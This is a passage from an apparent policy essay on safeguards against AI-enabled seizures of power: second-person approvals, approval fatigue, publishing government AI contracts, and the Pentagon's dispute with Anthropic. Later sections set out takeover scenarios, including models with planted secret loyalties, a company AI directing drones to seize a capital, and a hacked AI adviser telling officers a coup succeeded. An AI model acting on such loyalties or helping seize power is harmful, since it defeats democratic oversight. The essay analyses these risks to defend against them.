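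Controls on employees also leave other routes to a model unprotected, since requiring a second person's approval protects only the routes where it is required. In 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no filters blocking dangerous biology. Anthropic closed the gap the day it found out, but it found out from an outside tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it has since cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights.

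### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to end it. The special forces' helicopters needed clearance to cross restricted airspace over Seoul. Officers in a separate command, who had not been told the purpose of the flight, withheld clearance for about 40 minutes, until army headquarters overruled them. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun later testified that he was ordered to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way there. A deputy director of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, testified that he ignored a request to help track down politicians for arrest.

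By about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The helicopters were delayed because one command needed another's consent, which is the closest this story comes to multi-party authorization. Army headquarters could override the refusal, but the delay had already given legislators time to reach the chamber. A compulsory delay may therefore be worth having on its own, provided that the legislature learns of the request when the delay begins.

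Most of the other resistance was improvised, and not everyone resisted. Soldiers broke into the building, and police blocked its gates. The night is good evidence that a few reluctant people in the right places can make a plan fail, but we cannot reliably estimate from it how many would refuse in another country.

Automation could remove all of these people. An air traffic system might clear any flight with a valid military code, and robots would cross the bridge. Davidson's account of how coups work suggests that automation could also stop hesitation from spreading. Soldiers side with whoever they expect to win, so when some visibly hesitate, others do too. Machines that ignore what other units are doing would not react this way.

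### When two people are worse than one

The "four-eyes principle", which requires two people to take a decision together, is standard advice against corruption. Jan Schikora tested it in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011). One participant could offer a bribe to another who played a public official, and an official who returned the favour harmed other participants. Corruption rose when two people had to make the official's decision jointly. In their messages to each other, arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the people who would be hurt.

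In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people privately roll dice and report the results, and both partners earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but participants reported matches in about 82% of rounds. Cheating fell when one partner's pay no longer depended on a match.

The stakes in these games were small, and nobody risked prison. The games also rewarded both partners for cheating, which a well-designed approval rule would avoid. People who approve powerful uses of AI should therefore gain nothing if the order goes ahead. An AI company's chief scientist and chief financial officer, both holding shares, are poor choices to check its chief executive. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose asking who can fire the checker and who pays the checker's pension.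 They cite NASA, where a team with separate managers and a separate budget checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

Approvers are most independent when they come from different branches of government. Judges already approve search warrants, so requiring a judge's approval to aim AI surveillance at a legislator would not be unusual. Giving members of Congress a vote on individual orders would be harder in the United States, because the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto" in 1983. Approvers inside the executive branch are easier to appoint, but a president can also dismiss them more easily.

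Another danger is that approvers who work together for years learn what they can get away with. Klaus Abbink's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004) compared a bribery game in which the same pairs met repeatedly with one in which partners changed each round. Changing partners reduced both the bribes and the harmful decisions they bought. Software could apply the same idea by choosing the panel for each request at random from a pool of 30 trained approvers, which would also make it harder for a plotter to know whom to win over.

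Approvers should vote separately, before they learn how the others voted, and silence should count as a refusal. Otherwise, people may not object because they think everyone else agrees. Davidson describes plotters who summon the senior generals, announce that everybody present supports the coup, and meet no objection.

### Approving without looking

Approvers probably fail more often from fatigue than from corruption. Coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent approved 93% of these requests. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, though experienced users also interrupted it more often.

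Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does get people into the habit of saying yes. Anthropic also found that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, while warnings were arriving faster than people could deal with them.

Suppose each of three approvers reads only half of the requests and approves the rest without reading them. If an approver who reads an unlawful order goes along with it 20% of the time, each of the three goes along with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. All three do so 22% of the time, slightly more often than a single approver who reads every request.

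The simplest remedy is to require approval less often. An approver who sees five requests a week can read them all, so the rule should cover actions like copying a model's weights or changing who can command a drone fleet, but not routine work. Agents that run for months raise the opposite problem, because one approval covers everything they do later. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a stated purpose, an expiry date, and only the permissions it needs.

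Test requests can show whether approvers are paying attention. Airport security services test screeners this way, using software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If each approver receives ten unlawful test requests a year, flagging anyone who approves four or more would catch about 95% of those who tend to approve 60% of unlawful requests, and wrongly flag about 12% of those who tend to approve 20%. The tests have to look like real requests. They measure attention better than courage, since refusing a fictional order has no consequences for the approver.

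Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is unproven until somebody has used or tested it. They favor publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than the number of refusals. If no decisions change for several years, either all the requests were sound or approval is a formality, and the test results help to show which.

### Speed, especially in war

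Requiring several approvers takes companies a modest amount of staff time. If 1,000 requests a week each take two approvers ten minutes each, the work occupies about nine full-time staff. Delays are a bigger problem, because a researcher may lose half a day if an approver is asleep. In 2013, a former NSA employee told The Daily Dot that government agencies had been slow to adopt two-person rules because they were so cumbersome.

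Combat can move too fast for several people to approve each shot. A ship's defensive gun, for example, may have only seconds to hit an incoming missile. Approvers could instead authorize a mission's limits beforehand, including its targets, area and duration. The machines would then act at full speed within those limits, and only changes to the limits would need further approval. Stopping the mission should require only one person, just as a single "no-go" halts a rocket countdown.

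If the rule requires unanimity, an enemy could also paralyse a force by killing or cutting off one approver. A rule requiring four of five approvers would still work after the loss of one, and deputies named in advance can cover further losses.

Military planners will want an exception for emergencies, but a leader could abuse it. Yoon, for example, presented martial law as a response to an emergency. An exception that speeds up the defence of a ship at sea should not also let a leader send robots into the capital. Geofencing can separate these two cases, provided that lifting the limit on domestic use always requires approval from someone outside the executive.

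The rule could even help a plotter who got around it with, say, a tenth of the force, because the rest could not respond until several people had authorized it. Some units would therefore need standing instructions, approved before any crisis, to protect the legislature and the courts when those bodies ask for help.

### Which uses pass the four tests

Requiring more than one person to approve access to weights and unrestricted models comes closest to a no-regret use of this safeguard. It protects against theft whether or not anyone is plotting a power grab, and companies have adopted it without a law, as one would expect if it benefits them overall. Approvers can block access but can't grant it to themselves, and a company or legislature can easily change the rule. However, the current version probably does little to stop a chief executive. It would do more if one approver answered to an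 independent board or an outside body, but hardly any company has volunteered for that.

Review of training code does almost as well, because a second reader also catches ordinary mistakes. Strict separation between teams is more burdensome, since researchers often need to work across stages, so it is better described as low-regret than no-regret.

Requiring several people to authorize large deployments of military AI inside the country is also low-regret. The rule has fewer benefits in ordinary times, and it gives judges or other outsiders a veto that they could misuse in a real emergency. But orders for such deployments should be rare. If the rule cost $2.7 billion over ten years in staff and delay, or 0.1 units in the running example, and averted only 5% of the loss from a power grab, it would be worth having at a threat probability of 0.2%.

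Requiring signatures for individual shots in combat would fail immediately because the delay could get people killed. Requiring approval for every step an office AI agent takes would also fail, because it would use up the attention approvers need for the few requests that matter.

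## Publishing what AI the government buys and on what terms

Logs and second signatures only help with AI systems that somebody outside the chain of command knows about. Procurement transparency could reveal these systems early, because governments get most of their advanced AI from companies. Anyone planning to replace soldiers or officials with a loyal AI workforce would usually need a contract months before that workforce was in place.

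### What to disclose, and to whom

The table lists the six facts about a purchase that matter most, with my judgment of who should see each one if the system is military. For a tax office's chatbot, the public could see all six.

| Fact | What it could reveal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| System, including the model underneath | Several products that all run on one model | Cleared auditors |
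| Supplier | Contracts going to a leader's allies | Public, with some exceptions |
| Purpose | AI taking over jobs whose holders could refuse an order | Legislature |
| Price | An unexplained jump in spending on domestic security | Public, as totals |
| Permitted uses | A ban on domestic use that disappears at renewal | Public |
| Who can change or stop it | One office able to rewrite the system's instructions | Legislature and cleared auditors |

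The last fact bears most directly on a power grab. Suppose an interior ministry buys software that assigns riot police, and the contract lets the minister's private office change the software's instructions without telling police commanders. Readers would need to see that clause to notice anything unusual, because the price and supplier would look ordinary.

A plotter who has to register a purchase can describe it truthfully, lie about it or leave it off the register. Lying is risky because people at the supplier know what they built and can compare it with the public entry. If ten people know, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting a false entry, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. Without a public entry, they might never realise anything was wrong. Leaving the purchase off the register is harder if the supplier needs the entry to get paid. Slovakia has had a similar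 rule since 2011, under which most government contracts take effect only after publication.

### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought's list of robust rules includes buying military AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI would affect only part of the force.

Suppose each supplier's model has a 2% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance that the whole force is compromised. With four equal suppliers, the chance that three or more are compromised falls to about one in 32,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 7.8%. If a plotter can succeed with a quarter of the force while the rest does nothing, four suppliers are worse than one. The rule works only if the other three systems have standing orders to protect the legislature and the courts.

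When an agency uses AI for analysis and paperwork, having several suppliers lets it put the same question to two companies' models and examine the cases where they disagree. This gives it some chance of catching a model that slants its answers in somebody's favour.

The suppliers also have to be independent, which is hard to tell from a list of products. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Anthropic's Claude ran inside Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, all widely used in the federal government. An office that bought all three could have believed it had three AI suppliers. A register should therefore name the model as well as the product.

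### What governments publish now

The largest scheme is the American inventory of federal AI uses. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, up from about 2,100 a year earlier. Agencies state what each system is for and whether they class it as high-impact, but they don't publish contract terms.

The White House budget office set the rules in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to inventory their AI uses each year and sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, such as testing before launch and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive those practices but must publish a summary of the waivers. M-25-22, on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and sets up an online repository of procurement resources that only the executive branch can access, so legislators and the public can't use it to compare contracts.

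Neither memorandum covers national security systems. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its uses individually, and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Even the platform that 1.7 million defense staff have used doesn't have to be listed, so the inventory covers weather forecasts and benefit claims in detail but includes almost none of the uses that matter for a coup.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, could narrow the gap. It ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, with reporting requirements that follow the civilian ones "to the extent appropriate". It also ordered a classified annex, and it doesn't say that Congress or the public will receive any of the reports. When an agency wants an exception to keep working with a company that has repeatedly broken the memorandum's policies, it must report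 to two of the president's advisers. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship, but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group, dismisses that language as lip service.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires more detail per system, including who owns the tool, who supplied it, how it affects decisions and how staff review its output. It began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became compulsory for central departments in 2024, with an exemption for national security uses. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Departments have added more since, but the slow start under a compulsory rule suggests officials felt little pressure to comply.

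The EU's AI Act creates a database in which developers of high-risk systems, and the public authorities that use them, must register. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. Closed sections are a sensible compromise in principle, since someone independent still sees the entries. But the Act exempts military and national security systems from registration, and the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which would postpone most of the entries.

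### What contract transparency achieves in ordinary times

Governments have published ordinary contracts for long enough that researchers can measure the results. In *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (2020), Monika Bauhr and three colleagues studied about 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015. They measured corruption risk by warning signs such as tenders with only one bidder. Tenders with more published information had markedly fewer of these signs. Most of the effect came from information published before the award, when rival bidders could still use it to compete or complain. An earlier version of the paper estimated that publishing five more facts about each tender would cut the share of single-bidder contracts by roughly half a percentage point, a small change per contract that adds up to a lot of money across Europe.

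Honest offices may publish more, so this kind of comparison can't establish causation. Decio Coviello and Mario Mariniello used a stronger test. Italian law required wider advertising for public works auctions above a set value, and they compared auctions just above that value with auctions just below it. The more widely advertised auctions drew more bidders and ended in lower prices.

Ukraine went furthest, requiring most public buyers since 2016 to use ProZorro, an online system that publishes tenders, bids and contracts. In an early survey of businesses, about 29% said they had encountered corruption in the new system, compared with 54% under the old paper one. This before-and-after comparison relies on opinions, and firms that had given up on public contracts may have answered differently from those that stayed. The official savings figures are weaker evidence still, because they compare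 the final price with the buyer's own estimate, which the buyer can inflate.

Better evidence comes from a scandal in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the defence ministry bought supplies outside the public purchasing system. In January 2023 a journalist revealed that it had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv shops. The ministry blamed a technical error, a deputy minister resigned, and parliament soon required the ministry to publish the prices of non-lethal supplies. Even during the war, Ukraine decided that it could publish what its army pays for food without helping the enemy.

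I expect these benefits to be smaller for AI. Only a few companies can sell a frontier model, so advertising a tender won't attract many new bidders. Registers published after the purchase, like the American inventory, also come too late for the stage at which Bauhr and colleagues found most of the effect.

The cost is small too. If each of the 3,611 entries took 20 hours of work a year, the inventory would need about 40 staff and cost roughly $8 million a year, or $80 million over ten years. That is 0.003 units in the running example. Even if publication averted only a thousandth of the loss from a power grab, it would be worth the cost at a threat probability of 0.3%, before counting any savings on contracts.

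### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public record of a government's AI contract terms comes from a legal dispute over them. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department gave Anthropic top-secret clearance with those limits in place, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

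That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomy, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

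Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract text allows "all lawful purposes" and says the system won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A change in department policy could therefore change that limit. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, but the published extract gives a date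 only for the directive on autonomous weapons, in a sentence about testing.

Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the surveillance claim "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof. On March 2, two days after publishing the extract, OpenAI added language that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. It also said that the National Security Agency and other military intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. The timing suggests that publishing the extract improved the contract, although OpenAI presented the change as a clarification.

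### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly everything. The first law, written with foreign saboteurs in mind, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism.

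The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum dated one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Officials first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that the company can't access a deployed model, they argued instead that it might supply a malicious update. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

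On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The second law, from 2018, is broader. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. In the majority's view, the risk was real enough because Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the department has to keep updating. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was never meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

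The two rulings are consistent on the statutes, since the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on retaliation. Lin found that the government had acted against the company because of its speech, while the appeals court found that it had done so because the company refused to accept a contract term.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court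 had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### A check on the state or private control over it

Anthropic's defenders compare the company's refusal to a reluctant officer's. Goodwin and Salem find it alarming that only the company's resolve, not a law or oversight body, kept the department from using Claude in autonomous weapons. If AI replaces the people who might refuse, its maker's terms may be one of the few remaining checks. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

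Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that this power belongs to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Some facts supported him. An under secretary testified that Anthropic had suggested the department phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The department also feared that a model controlled by a hostile company could have hidden biases or back doors, which is the worry about secret loyalties. But the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque model, which weakens its case. If the fear is justified, it's a reason to audit every supplier.

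Anthropic's terms were a weaker check than either side implied because they existed only in a contract. The company couldn't see the department's requests to Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Its real power was to decline a sale, which delayed the government by several months. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department's technology chief said in September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers.

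The government could easily get around Anthropic's refusal because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Buying from several companies therefore makes a secret loyalty less dangerous, but it also makes it easier for a president to drop a company that refuses on principle. A government that adopts this rule has to rely on law for protection against a president's power grab.

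OpenAI's arrangement looks like a stronger check, since the company runs its own safety filters and says its cleared staff can verify that nobody crosses the red lines, but this also gives a private company more control. The arrangement is also in tension with the June memorandum, which calls for contracts that prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying a military AI system without government approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this the memorandum's central demand. Outsiders have no way to find out whether OpenAI kept its discretion over its filters despite that demand.

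### What disclosure would have changed

Publishing the terms earlier would have made both readings less troubling. If the public had known in 2025 that the military's main AI supplier prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, Congress could have written the limit into law or overruled it, rather than leaving the company with a private veto. Instead, most people learned of the dispute from press leaks in the weeks before the ultimatum.

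Publishing the full contracts would also show whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI a promise it had refused Anthropic. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, a Toda Peace Institute commentary, thinks that it did and that the only difference was the company. But judging by the published extracts, the terms may have differed too. OpenAI's limits mostly tie the department to existing law, while Anthropic's would have applied even where the law allowed the use.

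A legal duty to disclose would protect suppliers better than voluntary openness. The Pentagon's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. A company that must publish its terms can't be accused of publishing them to embarrass anyone, although the government could still punish it for the terms themselves.

Publicity deters only people who fear exposure, and it wouldn't have stopped the ban, which the president and the defense secretary announced on social media. But their posts later became evidence in Lin's court, and the lawsuit forced the release of documents Anthropic had never seen. The law also required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees, including why milder measures wouldn't do. His letters didn't describe any milder measures the department had considered. The designation went ahead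 anyway, which suggests that reporting to legislators is of little use if nobody can reject an incomplete report.

Publishing contract terms loses most of its benefit on classified networks, where the danger is greatest, because outsiders can't see whether anyone there obeys a public clause against domestic surveillance. Ryan proposes review bodies with security clearance and the technical skill to check that contractual safeguards work, along with public reports in which companies say which terms they have waived. The public reports are easier, because a foreign enemy learns nothing useful from a clause that bars spying on Americans. Limits on autonomous weapons are a harder case, since an enemy might learn from them how slowly those weapons will respond.

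That suggests splitting the measure in two. Publishing civilian purchases, total spending and standard terms comes close to no-regret, because it costs little and modestly increases competition. Having people with security clearances review classified systems is low-regret. It costs more, might lead to leaks, and in ordinary times is mainly useful for catching waste, but it covers the purchases that a plotter would care about.

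Officials who work for the president decide what is classified, and the president may be the one plotting a power grab. Forethought suggests that outside groups automatically track procurement decisions, emergency declarations and reclassifications, and regularly request AI contracts and other documents. It warns that outside scrutiny might be especially hard in classified domains, which may be the ones that matter most. Even there, it would be a warning sign if a series of AI contracts disappeared from the public record within a few months.

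## What the measures leave uncovered and whether they would last

A contract that disappears from the public record, a suspicious log entry or a missing signature is a useful warning only if somebody notices it and has the authority to demand an explanation. Logging, multi-party authorization and procurement transparency therefore depend on one another and on the people who read the records they produce.

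### How the measures depend on one another

An interior ministry might buy software to assign riot police. A parliamentary auditor would learn from the register that the software exists and that the minister's private office can change its instructions, and so would know which logs to request. The logs would show that somebody changed the instructions on a Sunday night and, if two police commanders had to approve any change, whether they did. Without the register, nobody would think to ask for the logs. Without the logs, the minister's office could claim that the commanders had agreed by phone. If no approval were required, the change might look odd but would break no rule.

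The auditor also has to be able to compel an answer. Suppose the register lists a system 70% of the time, its log is complete 80% of the time, and a reader with authority acts soon enough 70% of the time. The chance that all three happen is 39%, close to the 40% of the loss that the light package averts in the running example. If a leader replaces the readers with allies and the chance that they act soon enough drops to 20%, the overall chance falls to 11%, even though the register and logs are as good as before. These figures are invented, and they understate the value of approvals, which can stop an order without any auditor. But they suggest that a leader who wants to disable the package would start by replacing its readers.

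### What remains on each route

Procurement transparency helps early against an openly loyal AI workforce, because a government has to buy or build the machines before it can use them. Approvals can then keep any one person from commanding too many of them. Neither measure determines what a machine does when a properly approved order is illegal. Forethought tentatively suggests a hard limit that would prevent fully autonomous weapons from ever firing on a country's own citizens. A government could then send only human soldiers against an uprising, and soldiers can refuse. Developers would have to train that limit into the weapons, and testers would have to try difficult cases, such as a government that labels protesters foreign invaders.

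Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that it works even if the AI's training has gone wrong. An officer who could switch off a whole army could disarm the units defending the legislature, though one officer can safely be allowed to halt a single mission.

The gradual version of this route is harder to block. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. A leader with enough AI could enforce tax and licensing rules strictly against opponents and loosely against everyone else, and each case might be lawful on its own. Somebody who compared the cases in the logs would see the pattern, but approvers who saw one case at a time would probably approve them all.

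Approvals matter most against secret loyalties, since planting one means changing a model's data, code or weights. Once the loyalty is in place, the three measures do much less. The register would correctly list the supplier and the model, and the logs would show normal behavior until the system acted on the loyalty. The AI that reviews the logs might even come from the same developer and share the loyalty. Finding a well-hidden loyalty requires an audit of the model itself. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally a detailed history of changes to the code that produced it. It also calls for more research on detection, because an auditor with full access still needs a method that works.

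When a few people have exclusive access to the best AI, logs and approvals inside the company can make misuse harder to hide. Procurement transparency adds almost nothing, because a company that uses its own model doesn't make a sale. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive's AI replaces the staff, invents years of technology in months and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which take over the capital. Logs and approvals would offer little protection by then, because the company owns the logs and the employees who might have withheld approval are gone.

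Forethought's remedy for a sudden seizure like this is government oversight of weapons research and factories, based on what the machinery could make rather than its owner's stated purpose. That goes far beyond a light package and would be hard to apply, since many ordinary factories could make small drones.

The measures also leave a gap if a small group has exclusive access to the best hacking tools. If one company's AI designs most military systems in a hurry, the systems may share the same flaws, and the group could take over many of them at once. Plotters could also break into the AI adviser that most officers rely on and have it tell all of them that the coup has already succeeded. Several independent advisers would make that harder. Logs would record the break-in, but an auditor might not read them until the new government had taken power. Forethought concedes that tools for helping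 citizens coordinate wouldn't stop a sudden takeover with advanced weapons, and the same is true of most record-keeping.

### The loss that remains

In the running example, without the side benefit or the possibility of abuse, the light package averts only 400 of the 1,000 loss. If the threat is real, the country still loses 600.

The heavy package beats doing nothing when the threat probability is above 2.5%, but it beats the light package only above 4.75%. If the government has already paid for the light package and must pay the full 20 for the heavy one, the second threshold rises to 5%.

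Light measures therefore make heavier ones harder to justify, even if nobody becomes complacent, because they have already removed the part of the loss that was easiest to remove. Someone who puts the threat at 3% would choose the heavy package over nothing but should now stop at the light one. Someone who accepts Tom Davidson's 10% should still go on to the heavy package. The two can agree on the light package and disagree as much as ever about the heavy one. Logs might eventually help to settle that disagreement if they revealed an attempted power grab, but clean logs would be weak evidence that nobody was planning one, since a careful plotter would avoid leaving traces in them.

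The 4.75% threshold also depends on both packages continuing to work. Suppose a leader replaces the readers, and the light package then averts only about 11% of the loss. If the heavy package were unaffected, its advantage would grow and the threshold would fall to about 2.8%. But heavy packages need independent readers too. If the heavy package lost the same share of its effect, the threshold would rise to about 17%, and even someone who accepted Davidson's 10% would have no reason to choose the heavy package.

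### Whether safeguards would survive a leader who wants them gone

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power, but still expects them to help. Recent dismissals of official watchdogs are a test of its reasons.

It assumes other people will resist. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, and powerful people have a motive to defend a rule that gives them information or a vote. On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Senior senators from both parties asked for an explanation, and eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal judge found the dismissals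 unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

Resistance had worked better in 1981, when Ronald Reagan dismissed the inspectors general he inherited and complaints from Congress helped persuade him to rehire several of them.

Stronger legal protection doesn't always help either. Mexico's constitution guaranteed the independence of the institute that ruled on requests for government records. In late 2024 the governing coalition, which had enough votes to amend the constitution, did so to abolish the institute. A ministry that answers to the president took over its work the following year.

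People who resist seem to do better when they control something the leader needs. The dismissed inspectors could only sue, whereas Anthropic had software running in the Pentagon's classified systems that took months to replace. A court that holds the only key to an encrypted archive, or a state that holds its own copy of the records, would be in a position like Anthropic's.

Forethought also thinks that many would-be rulers are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy opportunity. If so, safeguards that a determined person could remove could still prevent most attempts. The 2025 dismissals don't fit this well, because dismissing 17 officials in one evening is a deliberate act. They aren't evidence of a planned seizure of power either. New presidents often want their own people, and the White House cited changing priorities. The argument suits company executives better. An executive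 might never plan a coup but might one day notice that nobody else reads the logs and that the company's best model will do anything it is told. The argument also means that a dismissal can matter long after the leader who ordered it has gone, because a successor who would never have dismissed a watchdog could still take advantage of the vacancy.

The third reason is the "veil of ignorance" about who will hold power next. The law on inspectors general is good evidence for it. After Trump removed several of them in 2020, members of both parties backed a stricter rule about explaining dismissals, and President Biden signed it in December 2022, although it limited his own power. But the uncertainty ends when somebody takes office, and Trump ignored the rule when he returned. The veil helps get safeguards adopted, while keeping them depends on people who are still uncertain about the future,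 such as state officials, judges with secure terms and legislators who expect to be in opposition.

The next two years may be a good time to legislate. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Democrats will take control of Congress in January, while a Republican remains president. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so neither party knows whom a law would bind in 2029.

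Forethought adds that removing efficient safeguards is harder to justify, but the Trump administration dropped even the nearly free reporting rule that the Biden administration had proposed for AI developers.

### Statute, contract or company policy

Safeguards that are easy to adopt tend to be easy to remove. According to Forethought, companies' internal policies are the easiest to adopt and remove, and laws are the hardest.

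| Legal form | What adoption takes | How it ends | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A majority in both houses and usually the president | Repeal, an expiry date or neglect by the executive | Courts, legislators and sometimes states |
| Contract | Two signatures | Expiry, renegotiation or a change of supplier | The other party |
| Executive directive | One official | A new directive | Mostly people inside the executive |
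| Company policy | A management decision | Another management decision | The board and staff |

Statutes take the longest of these measures to put in place. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, included one enacted AI law in August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Statutory duties can also expire, as the duty to audit the FBI's searches did in April 2026.

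Companies can write protections into their contracts without waiting for Congress, and these bind a government that signs. But the protections last only until the government finds a more accommodating supplier, which the Pentagon did within hours. Company policies are even easier to change. Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders from its security standard the same month it first applied the standard to a released model.

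A statute can make the weaker forms harder to abandon quietly. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They could still change the framework, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. A stricter rule for government could require the defense secretary to publish any change to the directive on autonomous weapons and then wait before it took effect, which would give opponents time to act.

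### Where adoption stands in December 2026

The annual defense bill is the most promising route for rules on the American government's own use of AI. Congress passes few laws, but it has to pass a defense bill and an intelligence bill every year. Forethought points out that it is easier to add provisions to these bills. The 2022 rule on inspectors general became law as part of a defense bill.

Earlier defense acts address autonomous weapons only through reporting requirements. The act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days if the directive changes. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither limits what the weapons may do or how many one person may command. In early December 2026, lawmakers were weighing whether to add stricter export controls on AI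 chips to this year's bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Those controls concern China's access to computing power, not the Pentagon's use of AI.

Three other proposals would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call two of them the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills yet.

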